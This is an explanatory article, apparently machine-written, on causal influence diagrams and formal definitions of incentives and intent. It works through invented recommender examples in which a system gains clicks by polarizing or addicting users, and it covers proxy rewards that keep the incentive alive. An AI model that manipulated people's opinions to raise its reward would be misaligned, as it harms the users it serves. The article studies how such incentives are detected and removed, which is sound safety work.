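# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to manipulate people

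## Influence diagrams and the causal language they use

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what the agent's reward depends on, and through which parts of the world the decision affects the reward. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams to find out what a system could gain from influencing. Sometimes the decision affects the reward through a person's opinions, tastes, or judgement of whether the system did well.

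If a system's reward depends on how a person reacts, the system can raise it by giving the person something they like better or by changing the person into someone easier to please, and nothing in the reward favours the first. Recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos a user sees next, are the usual example. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a recommender has to predict what its users will do, and predicts better if it makes them more predictable. The paper adds that it is hard to tell afterwards whether the system learned about its users, the users changed, or the system taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) says that systems trained for long-run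 results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a recommender optimized for immediate enjoyment that serves more and more short, stimulating content, which may shorten its users' attention spans.

### The parts of a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, explain their formalism on a very small recommender with three variables. The system chooses a post, D, which is either political or apolitical. The post affects the user's opinion, O. Post and opinion together affect the number of clicks, U, and clicks are the system's reward. The diagram has three arrows:

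D → O, O → U, D → U

D is a decision node, which most authors draw as a rectangle. U is a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond. If there are several utility nodes, the agent tries to maximize their expected sum. O is a chance node, which represents a part of the world that the agent neither chooses directly nor receives as reward. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents direct causal influence. Arrows may never form a loop, so if today's post shapes an opinion that shapes tomorrow's post, the diagram needs a separate opinion node for each day.

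Arrows into a decision node are instead information links, which show what the agent can see when it chooses. The three-node diagram has none, so its recommender chooses without observing anything. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one information link, in which a program recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the program sees only the step count from a fitness tracker, so step count has an information link into the decision and physical activity does not. A recommender that could see a user's click history would likewise have an information link from that history to D.

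Modellers can largely choose how much to put into one node, and may draw "opinion" as one variable or as twenty, but they have less freedom with the arrows. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) write in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that there should generally be a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forward) from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X could affect Y. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a claim about cause and effect. For example, leaving out O → U means claiming that, for a given post, the user's opinion makes no difference to clicks.

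### Structural functions and policies

The graph shows which variables affect which, but not how much. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving each chance and utility node a structural function, which determines the node's value exactly from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and one background variable. All the randomness comes from the background variables, which represent whatever the modeller left out of the graph. Each node has one, and the modeller assumes that they are statistically independent of each other. Formally, the model is a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩ of the graph, the background variables, the functions, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

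Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the background variable for opinion be the type of user:

- 40% of users are swayable: a political post leaves them polarized, an apolitical one leaves them moderate.
- 20% are polarized whatever they see.
- 40% are moderate whatever they see.

A political post earns 5 clicks from a polarized user and 2 from a moderate one. An apolitical post earns 3 clicks from anybody.

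The agent supplies the function for D, which the model leaves unspecified. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes, and optionally a private source of randomness, to a decision. Once a policy π is in place, every variable has a function and the expected utility $E_\pi[U]$ can be calculated. An optimal policy maximizes this expected utility. Always showing political posts yields 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 clicks on average, and always showing apolitical ones yields 3, so the optimal policy here is to show political posts.

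*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presents incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict a system's behaviour without knowing its implementation, assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues concede that the utility is a kind of fiction, since a deployed system with frozen parameters may receive no reward at all, but it still acts as if it were optimizing the reward it had in training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A frozen policy generally doesn't meet this definition, so the paper counts the training process as the agent. On any of these accounts, the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the system was optimized, and a badly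 trained recommender may miss a gain that the model shows is available.

### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

An intervention sets a variable's value from outside the model. The intervention do(O = moderate) replaces the function for O with the constant "moderate". The post then no longer affects opinion, but the post and opinion still affect clicks as before. Under this intervention, a political post earns 2 clicks from every user.

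A potential response is the value a variable would take under an intervention. $O_d$ is the opinion the user would have if the post were d, and $U_d$ is the number of clicks there would be. The background variables keep their values, so $O_d$ describes the same user rather than a similar one. Suppose the system shows political posts and d is "apolitical". For a swayable user, O is polarized and $O_d$ is moderate. For the other two types, O and $O_d$ are the same.

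The trouble with $U_d$ is that it mixes two changes. The user sees a different post, and the user also holds a different opinion. Pulling these apart takes a nested counterfactual, in which the value imposed by one intervention is itself the result of another:

$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon)$$

Here ε is one setting of all the background variables, which in this model amounts to one particular user. We first work out what opinion that user would have had after post d. We then return to the post the system actually shows, set the opinion to that value, and read off the clicks, so d affects U only through O.

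In the invented model, a swayable user now sees a political post but holds the moderate opinion they would have had after an apolitical post, so they click 2 times. Permanently polarized users still click 5 times and permanently moderate users still click 2 times, so the average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 clicks.

| Quantity (policy: political; d: apolitical) | Post the user sees | Opinion the user has | Expected clicks |
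|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | political | as after a political post | 3.8 |
| $U_d$ | apolitical | as after an apolitical post | 3.0 |
| $U_{O_d}$ | political | as after an apolitical post | 2.6 |

Of the 3.8 clicks on political posts, 1.2 come from changed opinions. Without that effect, political posts would get 2.6 clicks, fewer than apolitical ones. The formal definition of gaining through a variable, called an instrumental control incentive, is based on comparing $U$ with $U_{O_d}$.

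The idea comes from work on direct and indirect effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, one withholds the drug and asks whether the patient would recover if they took as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug.

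Nobody can run that trial directly, because finding out how much aspirin a patient takes on the drug requires giving them the drug. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis on this framework, reports the resulting criticism that quantities combining two incompatible interventions rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. In the posts model, the assumption is that the background variables are independent. The data never include a swayable user who has seen a political post and stayed moderate. The figure of 2.6 depends on the assumption that such a user would click as permanently moderate users do, so it is wrong if swayable people are also unusually inclined to click.

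### Why the arrows must be causal

Statistical association does not determine the direction of an arrow. In an example from Carey, half of all sprinklers are on, and 90% of healthy lawns have a sprinkler that is on. Laying healthy turf does not switch on any sprinklers, so the chance that the sprinkler is on stays at 50%. The joint probabilities fit an arrow in either direction between sprinkler and grass, but only an arrow from sprinkler to grass implies that laying turf leaves this chance unchanged.

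One variable can influence another even when the two show no association. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) gives the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the bet is heads or tails, so a purely probabilistic diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from bet to winning. But for any given toss, the choice of bet determines whether the bettor wins.

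Experiments on the agent's own decision cannot always identify the right diagram either. Suppose every user could be swayed, so that opinion always matched the post. A model in which clicks depend only on opinion and another in which they depend only on the post could then produce identical data under every policy the recommender might adopt. Telling them apart would require setting the opinion independently of the post, which would change clicks in the first model but not in the second. Everitt and colleagues give a pair of diagrams with this property, whose joint distributions are all identical but whose incentives differ. The difference matters for manipulation because in the first model the system gains clicks by changing opinions, while in the second the changed opinion is a by-product.

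The weaker, probabilistic reading of the arrows is the older one. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that a single drawing replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their manuscript circulated as a 1981 technical report and reached a journal only in 2005, in a special issue that Horvitz (2005) introduces in *From the Guest Editor*. Judea Pearl's structural causal models provided a formal treatment of interventions and counterfactuals. Heckerman and Shachter already used the name "causal influence diagram", though they required causal structure only downstream of the decisions, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a diagram with structural functions that anticipated the present model. From 2019 Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Eric Langlois, Pedro Ortega, Shane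 Legg and others, many of them at DeepMind, combined influence diagrams with Pearl's models. They used the diagrams to predict what a trained system would do, whereas decision analysts had used them to help people choose well. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces how the framework was then extended to settings with several agents, building on earlier diagrams by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also states its problem in this framework.

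### What a proof about a diagram covers

Many of the results in this field use a graphical criterion, which is a rule for drawing conclusions from a graph's arrows alone. A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive in a graph, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if it rules out an incentive whenever no model with that graph has it.

The posts diagram shows how such a proof can work without any data. If we remove the arrow O → U, the function for clicks takes only the post and a background variable as inputs. Setting the opinion to any value therefore doesn't change clicks, and $U_{O_d} = U$ for every user. The recommender can't gain clicks by influencing opinion in any model with the remaining arrows, whatever the mix of user types or the number of clicks each post earns.

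With the arrow in place, we can draw only the much weaker conclusion that some model with that graph contains the incentive. The actual model may not, for instance if every user is permanently moderate. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and Everitt and colleagues list the inability to compare the strength of incentives among the method's limits.

They also note that the modeller has to know the causal relationships. This is easier where an arrow follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective, as D → U does if they reward the system for each click. It is harder for arrows that run through a person, because the system's design documents can't establish how a post affects someone's opinion. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the diagram without much justification, and they propose experiments to check it. A proof holds for every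 model with the arrows as drawn. If opinion affects clicks and the modeller left that arrow out, the proof is still valid, but it does not apply to the recommender that people are using.

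## A content recommender that gains by changing its users' opinions

Everitt and colleagues defined the instrumental control incentive, which formalizes the idea that a recommender can gain clicks by changing a user's opinions. The incentive is instrumental because the recommender is rewarded only for clicks, so changing an opinion helps it only if more clicks follow.

### The definition

Let π* be an optimal policy and let $\mathrm{pa}_D$ stand for what the agent observes before it decides. As before, $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if the agent keeps to its actual decision but X takes the value it would have had after some other decision d. A model with one decision contains an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible observation and some alternative decision d for which

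$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

The following example uses invented numbers. A recommender shows one post now, and the user comes back later to a feed that the recommender does not choose. The post affects clicks now and the user's opinion, and the opinion affects clicks later. The reward is the sum of clicks now and clicks later.

| Post | Clicks now | Opinion afterwards | Clicks later | Total |
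|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | moderate | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | extreme | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The optimal policy is to show outrage. To test for the incentive, we keep the outrage post but give the user the opinion they would have had after the calm one. They still click 0.4 times now, but only 0.2 times later, for a total of 0.6. The total is 1.0 when the outrage post does change their opinion, so the incentive is present. The outrage post is less popular than the calm one, and the recommender would show the calm one if the outrage post had no effect on opinion.

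Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe the same test in another way. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, X has an instrumental control incentive. With two posts there are four combinations:

| | Opinion as after calm | Opinion as after outrage |
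|---|---|---|
| Current clicks from calm post | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Current clicks from outrage post | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The real recommender makes a single decision, so it can reach only 0.7 or 1.0. The test starts at the optimal 1.0 and moves along the row.

### The link to indirect effects

This is Pearl's natural indirect effect, which the aspirin example illustrates. Carey and colleagues note that their condition is equivalent to a nonzero average indirect effect on utility through X, for some alternative decision and some observation, under every optimal policy. In the recommender example, replacing outrage with calm has a total effect of −0.3 clicks. The indirect effect, through opinion alone, is −0.4, and the direct effect, with opinion left as outrage would have made it, is +0.1.

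Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the same result here as the nested counterfactual, since −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, and Pearl confirms that this works in linear models generally. It fails in the earlier model of political and apolitical posts. Switching to apolitical posts there reduces total clicks by 0.8, from 3.8 to 3.0. The reduction is the same if opinions stay as the political posts left them, because an apolitical post gets 3 clicks whatever the user's opinion. Subtraction therefore gives zero, even though 1.2 of the 3.8 clicks on political posts come from changed opinions. It fails because post type and opinion interact in that model, with opinion affecting clicks only when the post is political.

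We also can't isolate an indirect effect by holding a variable constant. As Pearl explains, fixing the intermediate variable blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct one. To isolate the indirect effect, we have to keep the post as it is and set the opinion to what it would be if the post had changed.

### What the definition includes and leaves out

The condition holds if the two expectations differ for even one kind of observation. Suppose that 90% of users are settled moderates whom no post can sway, that the other 10% respond as in the first table, and that the recommender can tell them apart. A settled user gives an outrage post 0.4 clicks now and 0.2 later, which is worse than the 0.7 from a calm post. The optimal policy therefore shows calm posts to settled users and outrage posts to the rest. It averages 0.73 clicks, compared with 0.70 if everyone saw calm posts. The incentive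 is absent for settled users but as large as before for swayable ones. Someone who looked only at the average gain of 0.03 might well dismiss it as unimportant.

If the recommender could not tell users apart, showing everyone outrage would average 0.64, so the calm post would be optimal and nobody's opinion would change. The incentive would still be present under the definition, which requires only a difference in either direction, because calm posts combined with the opinions that outrage produces would earn 0.74 instead of 0.70. So an instrumental control incentive on opinion does not imply that an optimal recommender changes opinions. The recommender may be able to change them but lose more by showing outrage than it would gain from the new opinions.

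Because every optimal policy must meet the condition, the test can miss a worrying case in which only some of them gain by changing users' opinions. If the first table had a third option, a long film that earns 1.0 clicks now and leaves the user no time to click later, whatever their opinions, then film and outrage would tie. A recommender that shows the film gains nothing by changing opinions, so one optimal policy fails the condition and the model contains no instrumental control incentive. But a system that happened to learn to show outrage during training would also be optimal, and it would get 0.4 of its clicks by making users extreme.

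The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the person. Suppose that outrage makes users extreme about politicians and about the press, and that either opinion is enough to raise later clicks to 0.6. If we hold just one opinion at moderate, the other still keeps clicks high, so neither opinion alone has an instrumental control incentive, though the pair does. Carey defines the incentive for sets of variables as well as single ones, which covers this case if the analyst thinks to test the pair.

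### Proving the graphical criterion

All of these calculations needed numbers that designers rarely have. Everitt and colleagues proved that the arrows alone settle part of the question. A diagram with one decision D permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path of the form

D → … → X → … → U

where U is any utility node. X may also be the utility node itself at the end of the path. "Permits" means that at least one model with that diagram contains the incentive.

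**There is no incentive without a path.** If no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node, then there is no directed path from D to X or none from X to a utility node, because two such paths would join into one through X.

Suppose first that no path leads from D to X. The value of X depends only on its parents and its background variable, and the same is true of each of its ancestors, so tracing these dependencies back from X never reaches D. Changing the decision to d therefore doesn't change X, and $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting ε of the background variables. Forcing X to take the value it already has changes no other variable, so $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

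If instead no path leads from X to a utility node, setting X to any value leaves utility unchanged, by the same argument as for removing the arrow from opinion to clicks. So again $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

In both cases the two utilities are equal for each user, so their averages are also equal over any group of users that the agent could distinguish by its observations. The inequality in the definition therefore can't hold.

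The argument applies to every policy, not only optimal ones. If the path is missing, no policy can gain or lose through X, including a half-trained recommender's, so the problem with ties in the film example does not arise.

To prove the other direction, we start with any directed path from D through X to a utility node and build a model that has the incentive. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each node on the path after D copies the node before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. Total utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had after the decision 0, it becomes 0, the nodes after it copy the 0, and utility falls to 0. Because this change to X changes the utility, the model contains the incentive.

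For the recommender, this construction gives a model in which outrage makes every user extreme and users click exactly when they are extreme. The post's own appeal has no effect on clicks, even though the diagram has an arrow from post to clicks. This is allowed because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, so a structural function need not depend on all of its inputs.

Because of this freedom, a path never proves that an incentive is present. Carey leaves open the question of how often an incentive exists when the arrows permit one, but suggests that it might be provable that one almost always does, by analogy with a known result about statistical dependence. That seems likely, at least for simple diagrams. In the diagram for the calm and outrage posts, if outrage changes anybody's opinion, the incentive disappears only if the two later click rates are exactly equal,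 and real click rates hardly ever are.

An incentive that is almost always present may still be negligible. If extreme users later clicked 0.2001 times instead of 0.6, the criterion would give the same answer, but the optimal recommender would show calm posts. To learn how strong the incentive is, a company would have to measure how much its posts change opinions and how much opinions affect clicks, and once it had good estimates of both, it would have little use for the criterion.

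### Gaining from control without having it

Decision analysts had an older concept for variables that are worth influencing. A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by setting that variable itself, in addition to making its usual decision. Formally, some function g that replaces the structural function of X satisfies

$$\max_{\pi} E_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} E_\pi[U_g]$$

The first version of this incentive framework, in 2019, defined an incentive to intervene as value of control. Carey and colleagues objected that this definition includes events the agent has no way to bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

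Everitt and colleagues include in their diagram the opinions users held before they saw any posts. Suppose a calm post leaves opinions unchanged. If users already held extreme opinions, the recommender could show them calm posts and get 0.5 clicks now and 0.6 later, for a total of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The original opinions therefore have value of control. But they have no instrumental control incentive, because no post can change what a person thought before seeing it, so the diagram has no path from the decision to that node.

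| Variable | Could earn more by setting it freely | A post can change it | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion before the post | yes | no | no |
| Opinion after the post | yes | yes | yes |
| Sleep, if it does not affect clicks | no | yes | no |

The last row concerns a side effect. If outrage posts keep users awake, and tired users click as much as rested ones, the recommender gains nothing from the lost sleep but still causes it. Proving that a variable has no instrumental control incentive therefore does not prove that the system won't affect it.

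The graphical test for value of control is looser because the decision doesn't have to be able to affect the variable X. The test requires only a directed path from X to a utility node, once the modeller has deleted any information links that can't improve the decision. Everitt and colleagues, in their post for the working group, give the example of a man who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but not from controlling whether his newspaper arrives, because the newspaper could affect the grass only through his decision and contains nothing that helps him decide.

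The post presents instrumental control incentives as a refinement of value of control, covering the variables that an agent is "both able and willing to control". This is right for the arrows in the diagram, apart from the deleted links, but in a particular model a variable can have an instrumental control incentive and no value of control. This happens to X in the copying model from the proof, because the optimal policy already sets X to 1 and direct control over it could add nothing. The same would be true of users' opinions if a recommender had already made all its users as extreme as it profitably could.

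Checking for value of control is still useful to a designer who plans to extend a system. If a company adds a chatbot to its recommender, the new system may be able to influence things the old one could not, such as which friends a user talks to. A variable that previously had only value of control can then gain an instrumental control incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

### Several decisions

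Real recommenders choose posts repeatedly, and whether the system has an incentive at one choice can depend on what it does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. The agent's second decision has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the agent set the first digit to 9, but not if it set the first to 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever it does next. Similarly, a recommender that sways a user's opinion on Monday gains nothing from doing so if it shows only cooking videos on Tuesday and everybody likes those equally.

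Because of this, Carey distinguishes several versions of the incentive. The strictest requires the incentive to be present at a given decision whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. Weaker versions require it under every optimal policy, or under at least one optimal policy. The weakest requires it only under at least one policy, optimal or not. Each version implies all the weaker ones, so ruling out the weakest rules out all of them.

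The single-decision proof also covers a recommender that makes several decisions. If we keep Monday's decision and turn every other decision into a chance node, any rule the recommender might follow on Tuesday becomes a structural function, and the proof holds for every choice of structural functions. So if no directed path leads from Monday's post through opinion to a utility node, no plan for Tuesday can give Monday's decision an incentive to influence opinion.

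Information links into the converted decisions now count as ordinary arrows, so a path may lead from Monday's post to the user's opinion, then to a click history, then to Tuesday's post and Tuesday's clicks. Opinion lies on that path even if it has no arrow to Tuesday's clicks, so the criterion can't rule the incentive out.

A path shows only that the incentive exists in some model, with some policy at the other decisions, and that policy may be a poor one that no trained system would follow. For the related question of which observations could improve a decision, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved the first complete graphical criterion for influence diagrams with several decisions. One alternative is to treat the whole multi-day policy as a single decision. According to the working group's post, this works only with a single agent, and it no longer shows which day's choice an incentive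 belongs to.

With more than one agent, even a diagram's conclusion that an incentive is absent can be wrong. Carey notes that if another party observes an agent's policy and reacts to it, the policy can affect outcomes through paths missing from the original diagram. Content creators are a plausible example. They learn what kind of post a recommender favours and make more of it, so the recommender's overall policy influences which posts are made, separately from the effect of any single post it shows.

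The same difficulty can arise inside one system. Many reinforcement learning systems have a part that chooses actions and a part that learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. Suppose we regard only the choosing part as the agent, and the predicted score as its utility. In the calm and outrage example, the predictor would learn from past users to score outrage at 1.0 and calm at 0.7. In the diagram, the post affects the score directly and not through this user's opinion, so under the criterion there is no incentive to change that opinion. The system still shows outrage. Carey uses an example credited to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to argue that two diagrams of one physical system can lead to opposite conclusions. Everitt and colleagues add that the choosing part behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world. They cite a condition proposed in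 *Discovering Agents*, that the single-decision criterion is safe to use when nothing else in the system adapts to the hypothetical change. That condition fails here because the predictor would learn different scores if posts stopped affecting opinions.

### Which arrow to cut

The recommender's incentive to influence a user's opinion depends on two arrows in the diagram, one from the post to the opinion and one from the opinion to the reward. Removing either arrow removes the incentive. Carey and colleagues say that designers can do little about the first arrow and should change the objective instead.

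The first arrow represents how what people read can change their opinions. A company could try to show only posts that sway nobody, but it would first have to know which posts those are, and it would have to give up everything users learn from. Carey observes that people discover new interests through what they see, and that we may welcome this as long as the system isn't manipulating them.

The second arrow depends partly on what the company chooses to reward. Opinions will still affect what people click, but the company doesn't have to reward the system for every click. In the example, it could reward only clicks on the current post. Then no path would lead from the opinion to the reward, and the calm post would earn the higher reward, 0.5 against 0.4. The incentive would disappear whatever the policy or the numbers. This remedy is crude because it ignores later clicks, which also help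 show whether users were satisfied. A more refined remedy is to reward the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions.

Carey and colleagues describe a weakness in cutting the arrow to the reward. The new reward may depend on a proxy, another variable that tends to change with opinion. Suppose the company rewards the system when users follow more accounts, and outrage posts lead people to follow accounts whether or not their opinions change. The diagram has no path through opinion, but the system still has an incentive to show the same posts.

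Because the first arrow remains, a post can still change users' opinions even when the system gains nothing from the change. If the outrage post earned 0.6 clicks now instead of 0.4, a recommender rewarded only for current clicks would show it for its immediate appeal, and users would become just as extreme.

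## Testing whether an agent meant to change a person

Intent is a property of a particular choice, unlike an instrumental control incentive, which is a property of a decision problem whether or not any agent ever faces it. If a recommender shows someone an outrage post and the person comes away with extreme opinions, we can ask whether that change was a reason for showing the post or only a side effect. The answer matters for assigning blame and for predicting what the system will do next. If the change was a reason, banning outrage posts may only lead the system to choose another post with the same effect.

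### Intending to influence an opinion

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple thought. If an agent acts in order to affect something, it would lose its reason to act if that effect were going to happen anyway. Let π be the policy the agent chose, π′ a policy it rejected, and $X_\pi$ the value that X takes under π. In the simplest case, the agent intends to influence X if

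$$E_{\pi}[U] \leq E_{\pi'}[U_{X_\pi}]$$

The left side is what the chosen policy earns. The right side is what the rejected policy would have earned if X had come out as it does under the chosen one.

In the calm and outrage example, the outrage post earns 1.0. If the user were going to end up with extreme opinions regardless, a calm post would earn more, 1.1, so the recommender intends to influence opinion. By the same test, it does not intend to cause lost sleep, which doesn't affect clicks. A calm post shown to a user who loses sleep anyway still earns only 0.7, less than the outrage post.

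The full definition also has to handle agents with several reasons. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains from each death. He would still plant it if either one were certain to die anyway, because he would gain from the other's death. Under the simple test, he would therefore intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead let X belong to a larger set of variables that passes the test as a whole, provided that no smaller set inside it passes. This condition excludes side effects. For example, opinion and lost sleep pass together, but opinion also passes alone, so lost sleep is excluded.

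This clause can give debatable results. Suppose the outrage post earned 0.6 clicks now instead of 0.4, for a total of 1.2. A calm post would earn only 1.1 even with extreme opinions, so opinion alone fails the test. Immediate clicks alone also fail, since 0.6 now and 0.2 later make 0.8. Together they reach 1.2, so the recommender intends to influence both. Yet even if nobody's opinion could change, it would have shown the outrage post for its immediate appeal, because that post would earn 0.8 clicks and the calm one 0.7. And if the modeller had drawn a single node for total clicks, that node would pass by itself, opinion would belong to no minimal set, and the recommender would no longer count as intending to influence opinion.

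Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent". They discuss a runaway trolley that an agent can divert onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If one variable stands for both, the agent intends the death. Similarly, combining a user's anger and misery into one node called "mood" can change which of them the agent counts as intending.

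The verdict also depends on which rejected policies we compare with the agent's choice. A philanthropist in the paper can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and running either programme costs 1, so he picks the first programme, worth 8. If he were sure of the 5 schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 9, so the schools pass the test on their own and he counts as intending only them. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, guaranteeing just the schools or just the clinics would not make doing nothing as good as the first programme. Guaranteeing both would make doing nothing worth 9, so he counts as intending both. The authors suggest comparing an action with a default, or with what society regards as the moral choice.

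Whether a recommender counts as intending to influence opinion depends on which alternative post its choice is compared with. Suppose a milder outrage post makes users just as extreme but gets 0.3 clicks now, for a total of 0.9. Judged against that post, the recommender chose the stronger one for its immediate clicks and did not intend to influence opinion, but judged against the calm post, it did. An auditor who compares a harmful post only with other harmful posts will miss the intent.

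### Intending a particular outcome

Someone can intend to influence a variable without intending the value it takes. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to influence whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add two conditions. An agent intends to bring about X = x if it intends to influence X, considers x possible under its chosen policy, and would gain at least as much from x as from any other value it considers possible. They note that this definition does not match ordinary usage when luck decides the result. Someone who buys a lottery ticket would count as intending to win the jackpot, though we would normally say they hope to win it.

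Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find two faults in this account. An agent can count as intending an outcome that it has no power over, and it can count as not intending the outcome that was its actual reason. Their example is a recommender that maximizes watch time and can show addictive content. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system a high reward whatever it showed. Some invented numbers make the trouble visible:

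| User | Share of users | Hours after addictive content | Hours after dull content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Asleep | 10% | 8 | 8 |

Addictive content averages 1.7 hours and dull content averages 0.8. The best possible outcome is eight hours. By the 2018 definition, the recommender therefore intends the eight-hour sessions, which it can't influence, but not the one-hour sessions, which are the only reason to prefer addictive content.

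The repair is to guarantee an outcome for some users and not others. Formally, the guarantee covers a set w of settings of the background variables. Within w, X takes the value it has under the chosen policy, and outside w it responds to the rejected policy as usual. The outcome in a given setting is intentional if that setting belongs to some w for which

$$E_{\pi}[U] \leq E_{\pi'}[U_{X_{\pi|w}}]$$

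and no smaller w, or smaller set of variables, would do. If we guarantee one hour of viewing from everybody who is awake, dull content also earns 1.7. Leaving out any waking users brings the figure below 1.7, and adding the sleepers changes nothing. The recommender therefore intentionally causes the viewing of the users who are awake, and only theirs.

There may be more than one minimal set. Suppose four equally likely users all respond as in the calm and outrage table. Guaranteeing extreme opinions for any three of them raises the calm post's average from 0.7 to 1.0, which is enough. Each user therefore belongs to some minimal set, so the recommender intends the change in all four.

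Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Actual causation refines the simpler idea that an outcome would not have happened without its cause. For example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. Her throw still counts as a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without it. The proof needs only the simpler idea. If the rejected policy led to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, so a minimal set of settings where the outcome is guaranteed would leave that one out. In every setting that remains, the outcome would have been different under the rejected policy.

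Agents cause many things they do not intend. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car, does not intend to destroy the car in the narrow sense that lawyers call direct intent. Some legal definitions add indirect intent, which covers side effects that the agent knew were almost certain. The formal definition covers only direct intent. Under that definition, a recommender that foresees that its posts will make people extreme, but gains nothing from it, does not intend that effect.

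Blame can cover such cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base the degree of blame for an outcome on how much more likely the chosen action made it than an alternative would have:

$$\delta = \max(0,\ P(\text{outcome after chosen action}) - P(\text{outcome after alternative}))$$

In the earlier example of political and apolitical posts, 60% of users are polarized after a political post and 20% after an apolitical one, so δ is 0.4. The degree of blame is δ multiplied by (N − c)/N, where c is any extra cost of the alternative to the agent, and a larger N makes that cost less of an excuse. The agent's reasons don't affect the result, and the probabilities need not be the agent's own. A doctor who never read a drug's warnings is still to blame even if she thought the drug was harmless. The same would be true of a company that never looked into what its posts do to people.

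### Adding control and taking it away

Carey pointed out that we can also run the test in the opposite direction. Instead of giving the rejected policy the influence it lacked, we can take that influence away from the chosen policy and see whether it falls to the level of the rejected one. Assume that the chosen policy π is strictly better than π′, and let Z be a minimal set that satisfies the condition. There is additive intent to influence every variable in Z if

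$$E_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi}}] \geq E_{\pi}[U]$$

and subtractive intent if

$$E_{\pi}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \leq E_{\pi'}[U]$$

With a single rejected policy, additive intent is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's intent to influence. The two versions agree about the outrage post but disagree about the political posts:

| Chosen over rejected | Additive test on opinion | Subtractive test on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage over calm | 1.1 ≥ 1.0, intent | 0.6 ≤ 0.7, intent |
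| Political over apolitical | 3.0 < 3.8, no intent | 2.6 ≤ 3.0, intent |

An apolitical post gets 3 clicks from any user, polarized or not. Guaranteeing that users end up polarized therefore would not earn it more clicks, so the additive test finds no intent to polarize. But the recommender would stop showing political posts if they did not polarize anyone, so the subtractive test does find intent.

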